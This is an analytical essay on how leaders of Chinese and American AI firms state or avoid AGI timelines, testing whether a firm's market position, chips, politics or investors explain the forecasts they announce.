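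The updated model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose only from 40 to 45, and Alibaba credits part of the rise to other training methods. Li puts the new version in the same top group as the best Claude and GPT models. That looks generous, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 two months later.

In another experiment, the model worked for more than 60 hours on the part of a chip that carries data between components, and reduced that part's area by 42 percent without making it slower. It also made a smaller Qwen model run nearly twice as fast on a new Alibaba chip. Software can measure the results of all these tasks, just as it can check a proof or a program. The results are therefore much better evidence that AI can speed up AI development than that it will soon be able to run a company or treat rare diseases.

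### What the spending figures add

On the August 2026 earnings call, Wu argued for building data centres on grounds that didn't depend on AGI. 叶 (2026), in *云栖观察*, quotes him as saying that every way of earning money from AI, from software subscriptions to renting out chips, ultimately relies on data centres. He said Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building more of them.

By mid-2026, Alibaba had spent 190 billion yuan of the planned 380 billion. Its capital expenditure in the second quarter was about 67.7 billion yuan, 75 percent more than a year earlier. If all of that counts towards the plan and the pace continues, Alibaba will spend the rest by about March 2027, nearly a year early.

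The target of 20 gigawatts by 2032 is harder to compare with Wu's earlier plan for energy use to reach ten times its 2022 level. If energy use and capacity grow together, and Alibaba had 2 gigawatts in 2022, the new target is the same plan stated as an absolute figure. Goldman Sachs estimated that Alibaba had 5 to 6 gigawatts in September 2026 and would add 1 to 2 a year over the next several years. Even at 2 a year, it would have only about 18 by the end of 2032, so it would have to build faster later on to reach 20.

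Wu said a worldwide shortage of equipment for AI data centres was limiting how fast Alibaba could expand. The pace of its build-out may therefore reflect how many chips and electrical transformers it can get, so outsiders can't use it to infer when Wu expects AGI.

Lin Junyang, the Qwen lead who spoke at AGI-Next, left Alibaba around March 2026, and Liu Dayiheng now leads work on the Qwen language models. 新浪网's *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026) points out that Wu has taken charge of AI himself, while Tencent and ByteDance have each given the job to a specialist. Wu's speeches are therefore the best guide to Alibaba's official position, but he speaks as the head of a cloud business as well as an AI laboratory.

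### What does Joe Tsai mean by winning?

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, talks more about using AI than about where it is heading. In a 2025 talk at the University of Hong Kong, he said that whoever adopted the technology fastest would win the AI race, not whoever had the strongest model. At the Apsara conference in 2026, he spoke of "guiding AI from technological breakthroughs toward value creation".

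Tsai's view seems to conflict with Wu's reason for making AGI the first goal. If AGI would create the world's largest industry, having the strongest model should matter a great deal. Both can be right if several companies reach AGI at about the same time, because customers could then choose between them and the advantage would go to the companies and countries that used it best. Tsai would be wrong if one company reached AGI well before the others and kept its lead.

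Tsai was also more cautious about building data centres. In March 2025, a month after Wu's remarks on AGI, he told an investment conference in Hong Kong that he saw the beginning of a bubble. He worried about projects that raised money before they had customers. In August 2026, Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, said almost none of their chips were idle, according to 叶. By that account, Alibaba had enough demand for its existing data centres, but it is also building for demand it expects in 2032.

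### Robin Li's ten years

At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, Baidu's Robin Li said that AGI was more than ten years away. He defined it as AI as smart as a person, and said that even the most powerful models were far from that and that he didn't know how anyone would get there. Other people expected AGI in two or five years, but he worried that AI was improving too slowly.

Li gave ten years as a minimum, though people often shorten his forecast to "ten years". His earliest date is May 2034 and he set no latest date, so he would be wrong only if AGI arrived before then. Musk's forecasts, by contrast, are wrong if AGI arrives later than he predicted.

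Li's description of the models was fair at the time, when GPT-4 scored little more than a quarter of the maximum on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. But not knowing how to reach a goal is a reason for wide uncertainty more than for a minimum of ten years, because researchers might find the missing method next year or not for fifty years. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score fifteen months after Li spoke, and the mathematical results of late 2026 have made "far from that" harder to defend in some fields.

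Li's estimate shows how distant AGI could look in 2024 to someone who had already spent years and a lot of money on AI. He made it four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it is a poor guide to his views in December 2026.

In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that a foundation model, whether open-source or closed, was worthless without applications. He made a similar argument at Baidu's own conference in November 2025, saying that in a healthy industry, models should create ten times as much value as the chips they run on, and applications a hundred times as much as the chips. On that view, Baidu should build products now even if AGI comes sooner than he expected, because a better model would need applications too.

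Li's estimate of when AGI will arrive is compatible with Wu's claim that it is inevitable. The two disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Wu made AGI the first aim of Alibaba's AI strategy, while Li urged companies to compete on applications.

### Tencent and ByteDance

Pony Ma told Tencent's annual shareholders' meeting in May 2023 that he had first thought of AI as the kind of opportunity the internet offers once in ten years, but had come to see it as one that comes once in hundreds of years, like electricity in the Industrial Revolution. He argued that over such a long period, it didn't matter much whether a company brought out its light bulb a month earlier.

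Wu also compared AI to electricity in 2026, when he said that AI coding might be like the early light bulb, useful but not yet the product that changes everything. He concluded that Alibaba should build AI's equivalent of the power stations and the grid, while Ma concluded that Tencent could take its time. Ma's argument works if AI spreads as electricity did, over decades and through many companies, but it is much weaker if a better model helps to build the next one, because a month's lead could then grow.

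Tencent spent heavily despite its patience. Its capital expenditure more than tripled in 2024, to about 77 billion yuan, or nearly 12 percent of revenue. In March 2025 it planned to spend a slightly larger share of revenue that year, but in November it said it would spend less than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the company was giving its own products priority over cloud customers for the chips. The lower figure was therefore evidence of a chip shortage rather than a loss of faith in AI.

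Yao Shunyu, who leads Tencent's AI work, spoke for himself at AGI-Next, and his remarks do not commit Ma or Lau to a date.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has made AGI an explicit research goal. In January 2025 its AI laboratory, Seed, started Seed Edge, a programme for AGI research that would take longer than developing the next model. Wu Yonghui, a former Google researcher, took charge of Seed's basic research soon afterwards. Seed Edge gives researchers time to work on uncertain ideas, which makes sense whether ByteDance expects AGI in five years or in twenty.

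## Do Chinese firms talk about AGI dates less than American ones, and why?

Leaders of Chinese firms talk about AGI a great deal, but they give fewer dates for it than leaders of American firms. Musk, Suleyman, LeCun and Zuckerberg have all said roughly how many years away they think AGI or superintelligence is. Of the Chinese leaders discussed so far, only Liang Wenfeng and Robin Li have done the same for AGI, both in 2024, and Li gave only a minimum. Zhang Peng mentioned 2030 mainly to doubt it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that China's technology leaders openly pursue AGI but "don't give the shockingly fast timelines that their American counterparts do".

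These examples are hand-picked, and no published study seems to have counted how often comparable groups of Chinese and American executives give dates for AGI. The closest is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which coded 44 American and Chinese documents and rated how far the two countries agree on each kind of risk and each approach to governance. It did not compare predictions of when AGI will arrive, and it discusses only topics on which the countries at least partly agree.

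### What researchers expected

Surveys of researchers are more systematic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) report international surveys. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed Chinese researchers for *China's Advanced AI Research*. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) has the largest Chinese sample.

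| Survey year | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | Median wait for human-level AI of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | People with first degrees from Asia gave waits 49 percent shorter than those with North American degrees |
| 2020 | Two groups of Chinese AI researchers | Generalists split evenly between 5 to 10 years and more than 10; specialists in brain-inspired AI leaned towards more than 10 |
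| 2021 | 1,032 people in China, 29 percent of them AI scholars or developers | 2050 was the most popular date for "strong AI", followed by "after 2120" |

In the first two surveys, Chinese and Asian respondents expected human-level AI much sooner, the opposite of what one would expect from the leaders' public statements. But both surveys inferred where people came from by where they earned their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents to the 2016 survey worked or studied outside Asia. The results may therefore reflect the views of Chinese graduates in California as much as those of researchers at laboratories in Beijing.

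Zeng and Sun think Chinese respondents expect strong AI later than foreigners do. Their evidence is weak, because they compare a foreign forecast of about 2109 with the 89 percent of their respondents who chose any date at all, including "after 2120". They also distributed their questionnaire through WeChat, so most respondents didn't work in AI. The experts who responded were cautious, though. Only about 5 percent of respondents with honours from Chinese AI bodies thought autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030, while 21 percent thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly.

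All four surveys predate ChatGPT, so they don't show what Chinese developers expect now. But they make it unlikely that Chinese researchers have always believed AGI was further off.

### Does 通用人工智能 mean AGI?

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. China's top leaders used the term at a Politburo meeting in 2023, and foreign readers disagreed about what they meant. A follow-up article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, contrasted it with 专用人工智能, or specialised AI. Chan takes this as a sign that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. But in his translation, the article also calls 通用人工智能 "strong AI" and says it generalises from experience in a human-like way, which is closer to AGI than he suggests.

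The ambiguity matters less in newer documents. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 lists 通用人工智能 separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can't simply be another name for them in that document.

Company founders often avoid the problem by using the English letters "AGI", as Liang did when he said DeepSeek's destination is AGI. Much of the vocabulary comes from abroad. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a site by Chinese AGI enthusiasts that overwhelmingly cites Western sources. The site's ranking of AI leaders has nobody based in China above ninth place.

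Translators can also make a speaker sound more certain. In one English version of Eddie Wu's September 2025 speech, AGI "now appears inevitable". In the Chinese text that Chan quotes, Wu says the industry now sees it as a certainty, which leaves Wu some room to disagree. In November 2026, the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival in a 智能爆发. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates the term as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst".

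Selection is a bigger problem than wording. CSET quotes eleven Chinese experts on general AI, but it found the quotations while looking for signs of general AI, so they can't show how common such statements are. The only year in them is 2030, when one expert expects China's AI to lead the world. English-language readers probably see a disproportionate amount of AGI talk from Chinese executives, because foreigners want to read about it. They may also miss a date mentioned in passing at a shareholders' meeting.

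Counting words wouldn't settle how Chinese and American firms compare, because a government can rename the technology. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that, after President Trump ordered AI renamed "superintelligence", Beijing's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term. A word count would now show American officials mentioning superintelligence much more often, even if their views hadn't changed.

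### Chips

The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to promise AGI soon. At AGI-Next in January 2026, Chinese executives named limited computing capacity and American export controls as key obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic, describes a funding round from China's industry ministry that had AGI as a focus. Its projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 GPUs, while American companies were building clusters about 100 times as large.

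A chip shortage should only delay a company's own AGI, though, so a Chinese founder could still say that Americans will build AGI in 2028. Having more chips hasn't led firms to give more dates for AGI either. Zhipu, which has a large cluster, is an example.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), argues that each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has. The United States has plenty of chips, so Americans picture software rapidly improving itself. China has fewer chips but a strong robotics industry, so its scientists picture intelligence developing more slowly through contact with the physical world. That would push dates back, since an AGI that has to master physical work will take longer to build. But the theory doesn't fit Liang, China's best-known AI founder, who is short of chips yet puts robots last.

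### The AI Plus plan

Executives who want to support government policy can repeat its target dates for AI adoption instead of predicting when AGI will arrive. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan for using AI throughout the economy. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but Chan found no direct reference to AGI in it. He compares it to the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, which also tried to get existing industries to use a new technology.

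Public money is spread just as widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, covering robots, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as chips and algorithms. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the companies' interest in other kinds of progress partly to this policy and partly to constraints on the industry.

Wu is the best counterexample. He gave his speech on superintelligence a month after the plan came out, even though Alibaba sells the kind of cloud services that wider adoption requires. DeepSeek has shown little interest in applications. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had considered shutting down its consumer products. If the plan discouraged talk of AGI in general, Wu and Liang should have been quieter about the goal. The plan might still discourage dates, but nothing in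 it explains why it would.

### Political risk

Chinese executives have good reasons to avoid attracting too much attention. Premier Li Keqiang praised Alibaba and invited Jack Ma to exclusive meetings in 2013, but regulators later targeted the company in a wider crackdown on technology firms. Baidu had a demonstration of its Ernie chatbot ready in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing the chatbot to the public. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

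Talking about AGI doesn't seem dangerous in itself. Several state-backed institutes have AGI (通用人工智能) in their names, and Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, talked publicly about his route to AGI around the time he met Premier Li Qiang in early 2026. A date could be more sensitive than the goal, because it also suggests when many people might lose their jobs. A DeepSeek researcher has warned that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years, but Chan describes this warning as rare.

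If politics were the main reason, leaders should be more willing to give dates in private. Liang gave no date for AGI at his investor meeting, even though he presumably didn't expect the public to read his remarks. He was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round. This counts against the idea that he has a date in mind and only hides it from the public, but it was just one meeting, and he may not have trusted everyone in the room.

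Asking executives about political pressure may not help much. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that laboratory leaders at the World AI Conference in Shanghai said they faced no government pressure to stop publishing their models. Yet press reports at the time said Beijing was considering restricting exports of the most advanced models.

### What investors pay for

Investors once gave Chinese founders little reason to promise AGI. In an April 2025 ChinaTalk article, an imaginary sceptic said that every major Chinese AI startup was valued at $3.3 billion or less, except DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, about 90 times as much. The Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, though by February 2025 he said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. A founder raising money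 from investors like Zhu would have done better to talk about customers than about AGI.

That changed in 2026, when investors rushed to buy Zhipu's shares. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* that experts considered Chinese AI companies overvalued. If founders had avoided dates mainly because investors didn't care about AGI, they should have started giving dates once investors did. Zhipu adopted a stricter definition of AGI instead. Investors' lack of interest therefore explains founders' caution in 2024 better than in 2026, unless founders hadn't changed their habits yet.

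### The case that China is serious about AGI

Some analysts think foreigners mistake different language for a lack of ambition. A CSET study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 found that most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. It concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* calls AGI a shared goal of Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* says many Chinese scientists doubt that language models will lead to AGI and are pursuing other routes. Someone who looks only for giant language models could miss this research.

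The papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists are working on the problem, but weaker evidence about AGI in the sense used here, because CSET often means something less demanding. It uses "general AI" for broadly capable software that can work on its own in new situations, whether or not it reaches human level.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* relies more on interpretation. It argues that an earlier speech by Xi Jinping presupposed AGI ambitions, though he didn't use the term. That may be true, but if a speech that never mentions AGI can count as evidence of those ambitions, it is hard to say what Xi could have said that would count against them.

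In February 2026, Chan argued that a government racing to AGI would import as many Nvidia chips as it could, pool the country's computing power, and stop companies from publishing their best models. China was doing none of these. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But the possible export restrictions and the wording of the Five-Year Plan have since weakened Chan's case a little.

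Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people think. Zhipu's large budget for self-improvement supports his view, though a company can be serious about AGI without claiming to know when it will arrive.

### Belief or habit?

The difference may also have as much to do with Americans as with the Chinese. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans treat AGI as the "anchor" for everything in AI, so every accident or mathematical result makes them ask whether AGI is close. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, suspects that Western developers are trying to build the futures they read about in science fiction as children. He calls this a "hot take", and it would be hard to test. If he is right, though, they may well be more comfortable putting a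 date on AGI.

Chinese leaders do get asked for dates, as Liang was by both a journalist and his investors. An anonymous survey that asked staff at leading Chinese and American companies the same question, with the same definition of AGI, could help separate what people believe from what they are used to saying. Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent offers a smaller test. If the way he talks about dates changed but his technical views didn't, that would suggest habit or pressure. Until there is such evidence, a missing date shouldn't count as a late forecast, because a founder might decline to answer whether he privately expects AGI in 2029 or has no idea when it will come.

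## Does a firm's market position predict the timeline it announces?

A firm's market position does not predict its announced timeline very well. Some cases do suggest that a firm's needs decide what its leaders say. xAI needs a great deal of money and promises AGI soon, while Microsoft has plenty of paying customers and its chief executive gives no date. But four Chinese startups have attracted investors without giving a date for AGI, and Alibaba published one of the most ambitious roadmaps even though it had enough cash to pay for most of its AI plan.

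### What the hypothesis predicts

The hypothesis is that challengers that need capital, staff or attention announce short dates, while hyperscalers that earn money from existing customers avoid dates or redefine the goal. Only claims about AGI or superintelligence count here, and a date is short if it falls within five years of the day the leader spoke.

A date matters to people who buy shares because money is worth less to them the later it arrives. Suppose a challenger has a 10 percent chance of building AGI that would make it worth $5 trillion, and investors want a return of 15 percent a year. In billions of dollars, that chance is worth

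$$\frac{0.1 \times 5{,}000}{1.15^{3}} \approx 329 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.1 \times 5{,}000}{1.15^{10}} \approx 124,$$

depending on whether AGI is three or ten years away. Bringing the date seven years closer makes the prospect about 2.7 times as valuable, although neither the firm's products nor its odds have changed. A near date can also help with hiring, since researchers who think AGI is two years away have little time left to choose where to work on it. And a startup with few customers will probably get more press from a bold prediction than from its sales figures.

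A hyperscaler such as Microsoft sells computing and software now, and announcing a short timeline could lose it sales. A bank that expects AI to do a whole job in 18 months may put off buying an assistant that helps with half of it. The bank will also still be a customer when the date passes, and may remember if the prediction was wrong. Nadella's growth test avoids both problems by redefining the goal. It focuses on what customers achieve with AI, and Microsoft can sell them help with that no matter when AGI arrives.

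Both mechanisms could work in reverse. A challenger two years behind might prefer AGI to be far away because it needs time to catch up, as ChinaTalk suggested about DeepSeek. A hyperscaler that builds data centres before it has customers for them might want its shareholders to think AGI is close. It is easy to find a motive for almost any forecast after hearing it, so the hypothesis has to rule something out. It would count against the hypothesis if challengers raised money without naming a date, if hyperscalers named early dates, if leaders kept their dates when their firm's needs changed, or if two leaders of the same firm gave very different forecasts.

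### Ten firms in December 2026

The table gives index scores for six of the ten firms. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October to cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge, with most of the weight on questions or answers that developers can't see. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 in November. xAI and Alibaba have since released newer models than the ones scored in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* and *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, so the table may understate how good their models are now. Baidu and Tencent have smaller clouds than Alibaba, but like Alibaba they get their income from current customers, so the hypothesis predicts the same for them.

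| Firm | Type | Score | Main revenue | Need for outside capital | Claim about AGI or superintelligence, and horizon | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Challenger | 31 | AI services and computing leases, satellite internet | High | AGI with Grok 5; superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 (16 months) | Yes |
| Meta | Unclear | 44 | Advertising | Rising | Superintelligence in "the next few years" (perhaps 2 to 5) | Depends on type |
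| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | – | Software and cloud | Low | No date; most digital office tasks by 2027 or 2028 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Challenger | 32 | Access to its models | High | No date since 2024 | No |
| Moonshot | Challenger | 46 | Subscriptions and access to its models | High | No date | No |
| Zhipu | Challenger | 32 | AI for businesses | High | No date | No |
| MiniMax | Challenger | – | Apps and access to its models | High | Five levels, no date for AGI; office work in 1 to 2 years | No |
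| Alibaba | Hyperscaler | 34 | Online shopping and cloud | Low | Three stages, no date | Yes |
| Baidu | Hyperscaler | – | Search advertising and cloud | Low | More than 10 years (said in 2024) | Yes |
| Tencent | Hyperscaler | – | Games and advertising | Low | No date | Yes |

Five firms fit the hypothesis, four don't, and Meta is hard to classify. Like a challenger, it is behind the leaders and has paid heavily for staff, but it earns its money from advertising and builds data centres on a hyperscaler's scale. The hypothesis predicts a short date from a challenger and a redefined goal from a hyperscaler. Zuckerberg's "next few years" counts as a short date, and "personal superintelligence" could count as a redefined goal. Because Meta could fit the hypothesis under either classification, it doesn't provide evidence for it.

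If Meta counts as a challenger, the hypothesis is right about six of the ten firms. Someone who knew nothing about the firms' finances and guessed that none would give a short date would be right about eight. The hypothesis does well on hyperscalers mainly because short dates are rare among the ten firms, and it does badly on challengers, for which it makes the more surprising prediction of a short date.

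The two short dates could also both belong to challengers by luck. With six challengers among ten firms, the chance that two firms drawn at random are both challengers is

$$\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Counting Meta as a hyperscaler instead means that one of five challengers and one of five hyperscalers gave a short date, so the rate is the same in both groups.

Including forecasts about office work would add Suleyman at Microsoft, a hyperscaler, and MiniMax, a challenger, which wouldn't support the hypothesis much either. Nadella and Suleyman both work for Microsoft and have the same customers, but Nadella hopes AI will transform growth in 20 to 25 years, while Suleyman expects it to outdo people at many digital tasks by 2028. Microsoft's market position can't explain this difference, but their jobs might, since Nadella is responsible for the whole company and Suleyman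 has to recruit for a laboratory.

### Do firms that are behind promise more?

Judging by the scores, a firm's market position doesn't seem to predict its timeline. xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu score within a point of one another, yet Musk gives the earliest date of anyone covered here, while DeepSeek and Zhipu give none. Moonshot and Meta have the highest and second-highest scores of the six, but of these two only Meta gives a time horizon.

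A firm's rank also changes too quickly to explain forecasts that stay the same for years. On 12 August 2026, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the index, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Musk made his "anything digital" forecast less than three weeks later, so he was hardly covering for a weak model. The same model scores 31 on the rebuilt index, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. The score fell because the new index contains harder tasks, such as scientific research in a terminal, on which Grok 4.6 did very badly.

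Whether a firm such as Meta looks like a desperate challenger or a confident leader also depends on the benchmark. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, judges compare pairs of finished work from 44 occupations without knowing which model produced which. In November, Meta's larger model, Muse Wonder Full, came second on this test and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro third. Both were within ten points of Claude Opus 5.5, with a margin of error of about 25 points on each score. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was seventh, and no Grok model made the top fifteen. On this evidence, Meta and Moonshot have caught up with the leaders at office work, but they are about 20 points behind on the general index.

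### When Musk's needs changed

Comparing firms at one moment can't separate the effect of market position from everything else that differs between them. Following one leader as the firm's needs change is a better test, because the leader's personality and country stay the same.

Musk, the best documented case, gave a short timeline before he had an AI company to finance. In 2020, three years before he founded xAI, he forecast that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. He already had something to gain from optimism about AI, because he ran Tesla, which was promising self-driving cars. But he made the forecast as a warning, which would have done little to help sell cars.

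Musk gave a shorter timeline after he founded xAI. In July 2023, the month he announced the company, he said superintelligence was five or six years away. Nine months later, he said AI smarter than any one person was about 21 months away. Between the two forecasts, Tangermann recalls, the *Financial Times* reported that xAI wanted to raise up to $6 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis in Musk's record, but the forecasts are not directly comparable because superintelligence is a harder target than AI smarter than any one person. Musk could have held both views in July 2023 and mentioned only one.

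In June 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI four months earlier, sold shares to the public. If the need for capital shortened Musk's predicted timelines, they should have been shortest then. But that summer his date for AI surpassing all people together was the same as it had been in January. This test isn't perfect, because American rules limit what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares, and they may have restrained him. Musk also can't sell any of his SpaceX shares until 2027, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That rules out raising the share price to sell his own shares immediately, though a high price would still help him pay staff and buy other companies.

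### SpaceX's money

SpaceX's accounts make it hard to say what kind of firm xAI now belongs to. Its AI segment, renamed "Super Intelligence", earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier. That includes income from Grok and X, but also from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. The segment earned more than Starlink, and SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion.

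By that measure, SpaceX has become something of a hyperscaler, with revenue from current customers, so Musk should have become vaguer about dates. Instead, he named the end of 2027 twice that quarter, in August and September.

But SpaceX also needs more capital than ever. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that the segment spent more than twice its revenue on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in three months. The analyst Craig Moffett argued that the build-out would need customers outside the technology industry, and SpaceX's filing didn't show how many it had. On 25 October Musk announced another $40 billion of debt to buy chips, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* put further fourth-quarter capital spending at up to $40 billion. Gerut reports that analysts expect the company's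 debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

SpaceX fits both halves of the hypothesis, which then predicts that Musk will both give short dates and avoid them. The way he presented the loan suggests how to fix this. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026), he cited SpaceX's investment-grade status and its revenue from Starlink and launches. Lenders care about these because they get the same repayment whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never, as long as SpaceX can pay. Shareholders gain from AGI much more than lenders do. A sharper hypothesis would therefore predict short dates from firms that need to sell shares, and make no such prediction for firms that borrow. Musk's silence about earlier dates at the flotation would still count against it, as would the Chinese startups.

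### Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek

Meta changed its vocabulary when it fell behind, but gave a timeline only after it had recovered. Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo discussed superintelligence and introduced new researchers, as one would expect from a challenger that needed staff. But he didn't say "the next few years" as his own view until August 2026. That month Meta's new model scored 54, against 61 for the leader, and tied with xAI for third place among American laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). If falling behind led firms to announce dates, one would expect him to have given his more than a year earlier.

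Financial pressure explains the timing a little better. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in 2026 while its debt grew, so it had more spending to justify. It had also started charging developers for its models after years of giving Llama away. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes this change as a move from open alternative to low-cost competitor. But Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta, so he needs shareholders' approval less than almost any other chief executive.

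The main change at Microsoft was to its contract with OpenAI, which until October 2025 had kept it from pursuing AGI on its own. Suleyman announced a superintelligence team the next month. Microsoft's customers and revenue had not changed, so its leaders' language seems to have reflected what the company was allowed to build more than how it made money. Suleyman was fairly modest about the team's prospects. He told Axios it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*), and he rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Three months later he made a much bolder forecast about office work, which fits the hypothesis better, though progress in coding agents could also explain it.

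DeepSeek did the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Liang Wenfeng gave his only range for AGI, two to ten years, in 2024, when he wasn't looking for investors, and gave none in 2026, when he was. The company had refused outside money for years before completing its first round at a valuation of about $52 billion, according to Reuters. 林 (2026) reported in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* that by July it was raising a second round at about $71 billion and preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. DeepSeek told prospective investors that it would put research breakthroughs first, keep publishing its models and not rush to make money.

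DeepSeek may have had such keen investors that it didn't need to promise a date. It wanted at least 10 billion yuan in the second round at a valuation of 480 billion, which means selling only about 2 percent of the company. Founders who struggle to raise money may be more tempted to name a year. This explanation is plausible, but it changes the hypothesis from needing capital to struggling to get it, and Musk, who gives the most dates, has rarely struggled to raise money.

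Zhipu is a second counterexample, because it responded to its new money by defining AGI more strictly and giving no date. Together with Meta and Microsoft, it suggests that when a firm's needs change, its leaders change their vocabulary more than their dates. A new word such as "superintelligence" can attract staff and headlines immediately, and nobody can later prove it wrong.

### Believers start AI companies

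Beliefs about when AGI will arrive may determine a firm's market position, rather than the reverse. People who think AGI is close have more reason to start a company to build it, and such a company will need a lot of capital. Its founder will then both predict that AGI will arrive soon and raise money, even if neither causes the other.

This selection effect can be large. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 technology executives expect AGI within five years. If 5 percent of them found an AGI company, compared with 0.5 percent of the other 900, there will be on average 5 founders who expect AGI within five years and 4.5 who don't. A view held by one in ten executives becomes the majority view among founders without anyone exaggerating. The same selection happens when boards choose leaders for AI laboratories and when researchers choose which laboratory to join.

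Comparing a person's forecasts from before and after they found a company can help separate belief from salesmanship. Musk's 2020 forecast, made before he founded xAI, suggests that belief came first, at least in part. LeCun is the clearest example, because his incentives reversed when he left Meta and his forecast hardly changed. This is evidence against the hypothesis that market position predicts forecasts, though it comes from only one scientist, who is unusually stubborn.

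### Personality, audience and country

Musk's personality, rather than xAI's market position, could explain his short timelines for AGI. He is optimistic about dates in general, including release dates for his own models, such as Grok 5. He could easily have given more cautious release dates, and investors gain little from one that a company misses by a year. If he gives short dates for everything, market position isn't needed to explain his dates for AGI. xAI is the best example of a challenger announcing a short timeline, and no other clear challenger has given one.

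Definitions also explain part of the gap between Nadella and Suleyman, but they are harder to treat as a separate explanation because, under the hypothesis, firms choose their definitions out of self-interest. Nadella kept his strict definition after Microsoft's contract no longer gave him much reason to, but he could have been avoiding the embarrassment of changing his mind.

Liang and Zuckerberg were less specific with investors than with other audiences, the opposite of what one would expect if leaders used dates to raise money. Liang gave a journalist a range but gave none to the people about to fund him. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors what other people thought about the timing of superintelligence, but he gave his own estimate, "next few years", in a public essay. A vague promise may be safer with investors than an exact one, because they can ask follow-up questions and can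 complain, or even sue, if they think a company misled them. Musk told staff that xAI might reach AGI in 2026 at the same meeting where he discussed its funding, so dates may do more to keep employees than to attract investors.

Country separates these firms better than market position does. Both short dates came from American firms, and only three of the ten are American. The chance of that happening at random is

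$$\frac{3}{10} \times \frac{2}{9} = \frac{1}{15},$$

compared with one in three for market position at its most favourable. That isn't strong evidence either, especially since anybody who tries enough ways of dividing ten firms will find one that works. "American" also isn't an explanation in itself. It stands for access to chips, what investors and governments want to hear, and the habit of asking every AI executive when AGI will arrive.

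Forecasts from the leading American developers help test whether firms announce their dates because they are behind. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. OpenAI depends heavily on outside capital, but Google could fund DeepMind from advertising. If these leaders give dates much like Zuckerberg's, being behind can't be the main reason for giving them.

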